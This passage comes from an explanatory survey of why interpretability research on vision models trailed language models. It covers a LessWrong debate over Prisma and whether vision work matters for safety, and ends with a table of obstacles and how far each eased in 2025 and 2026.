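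Language researchers were also evaluating networks, but they learned more about what the networks contained because they tested many specific properties. El Banani and colleagues did the same in vision with depth and surface direction. Scoring networks can therefore also show what they contain, as long as the score covers more than object classes.

### Safety research and the LessWrong exchange

Interest in AI safety has drawn many interpretability researchers to language models. Sonia Joseph, the lead author of *Prisma*, wrote in 2024 that the safety community's work on images and other data was "currently underdeveloped". She said that much of the early work on sparse autoencoders came from LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where safety researchers share their work. She added that most people at Meta's AI research lab, which is known for its work on vision, were unfamiliar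 with mechanistic interpretability.

An announcement of Prisma on LessWrong that year led to a debate about whether this mattered. The announcement called research beyond language crucial for safety because leading AI systems were starting to handle images and video as well as text.

One commenter agreed that studying other kinds of data was a reasonable way to diversify research, but found it odd to call this crucial because, in their view, mechanistic interpretability had not yet done anything useful in any domain. They compared it to worrying about building fusion plants in many countries before anyone had shown that fusion power was feasible. They thought researchers should check whether images pose additional problems, but that the priority was to show that the methods can work at all.

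Another commenter thought that studying images might teach researchers things that also help with language. Image generators are much smaller than language models with comparably impressive abilities, and for some image tasks the ideal output is known exactly. Language may also mislead researchers, because people already have names for its parts and tend to look for those parts inside the model. The announcement's author suggested that language could even be the special case, since people have already divided the world into words.

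Later results support the case for checking whether findings from language models hold for vision. The method for choosing a module in language models does not carry over to vision, CLIP's patch maps favour the background, and some patch tokens no longer represent their own patch. Someone who had studied only language models could easily have missed these problems. But these results don't show whether work on images is crucial, because that depends on how useful interpretability turns out to be for safety.

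The early language probing studies came from researchers who wanted to know what their networks had learned about grammar, so the focus on safety also can't explain why language probing took the lead. Safety better explains the later gap in work on sparse autoencoders and circuits.

### What has eased since 2025

These explanations are mostly researchers' judgments, not measured causes. Several come from papers that offer a remedy for the problem they describe. Basaj and colleagues blame the lack of visual words and supply some, Kim and colleagues point to the number of tokens and average them, and Prisma's developers blame missing tools. They may all be right, but none tested how much their obstacle had slowed the field. One could start to test this by counting probing and intervention studies before and after a tool or dataset became available.

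*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (February 2026) applied a circuit-tracing method to these models but still described them as harder to understand than language models. The table groups obstacles by whether they come from images or from researchers' choices, and gives a judgment of how far each has eased.

| Proposed reason | Source of the obstacle | What it mainly holds back | Eased in 2025 and 2026? |
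|---|---|---|---|
| Features are hard to name | Images, and partly how networks learn | Interpreting features found without labels | Partly, through thousands of hand-labelled features |
| Images have many patches | Images, but patch size is a choice | Circuits and comparisons between patches | Partly, but averaging loses location |
| Tasks are not predefined | Images and choice of experiment | Interventions | Partly, through images with the object removed |
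| No shared words or grammar | Images | The range of properties and some controls | Little for photographs, more for written words and artificial scenes |
| Tools and weights were missing | Researchers' effort | Interventions and circuits | Largely, for common ViTs |
| Probes mainly score networks | Researchers' habits | The range of properties | Partly, with more work on binding, number and physics |
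| Safety research focuses on language | Researchers' priorities | Interventions and circuits | Unclear, since nobody has measured the change |
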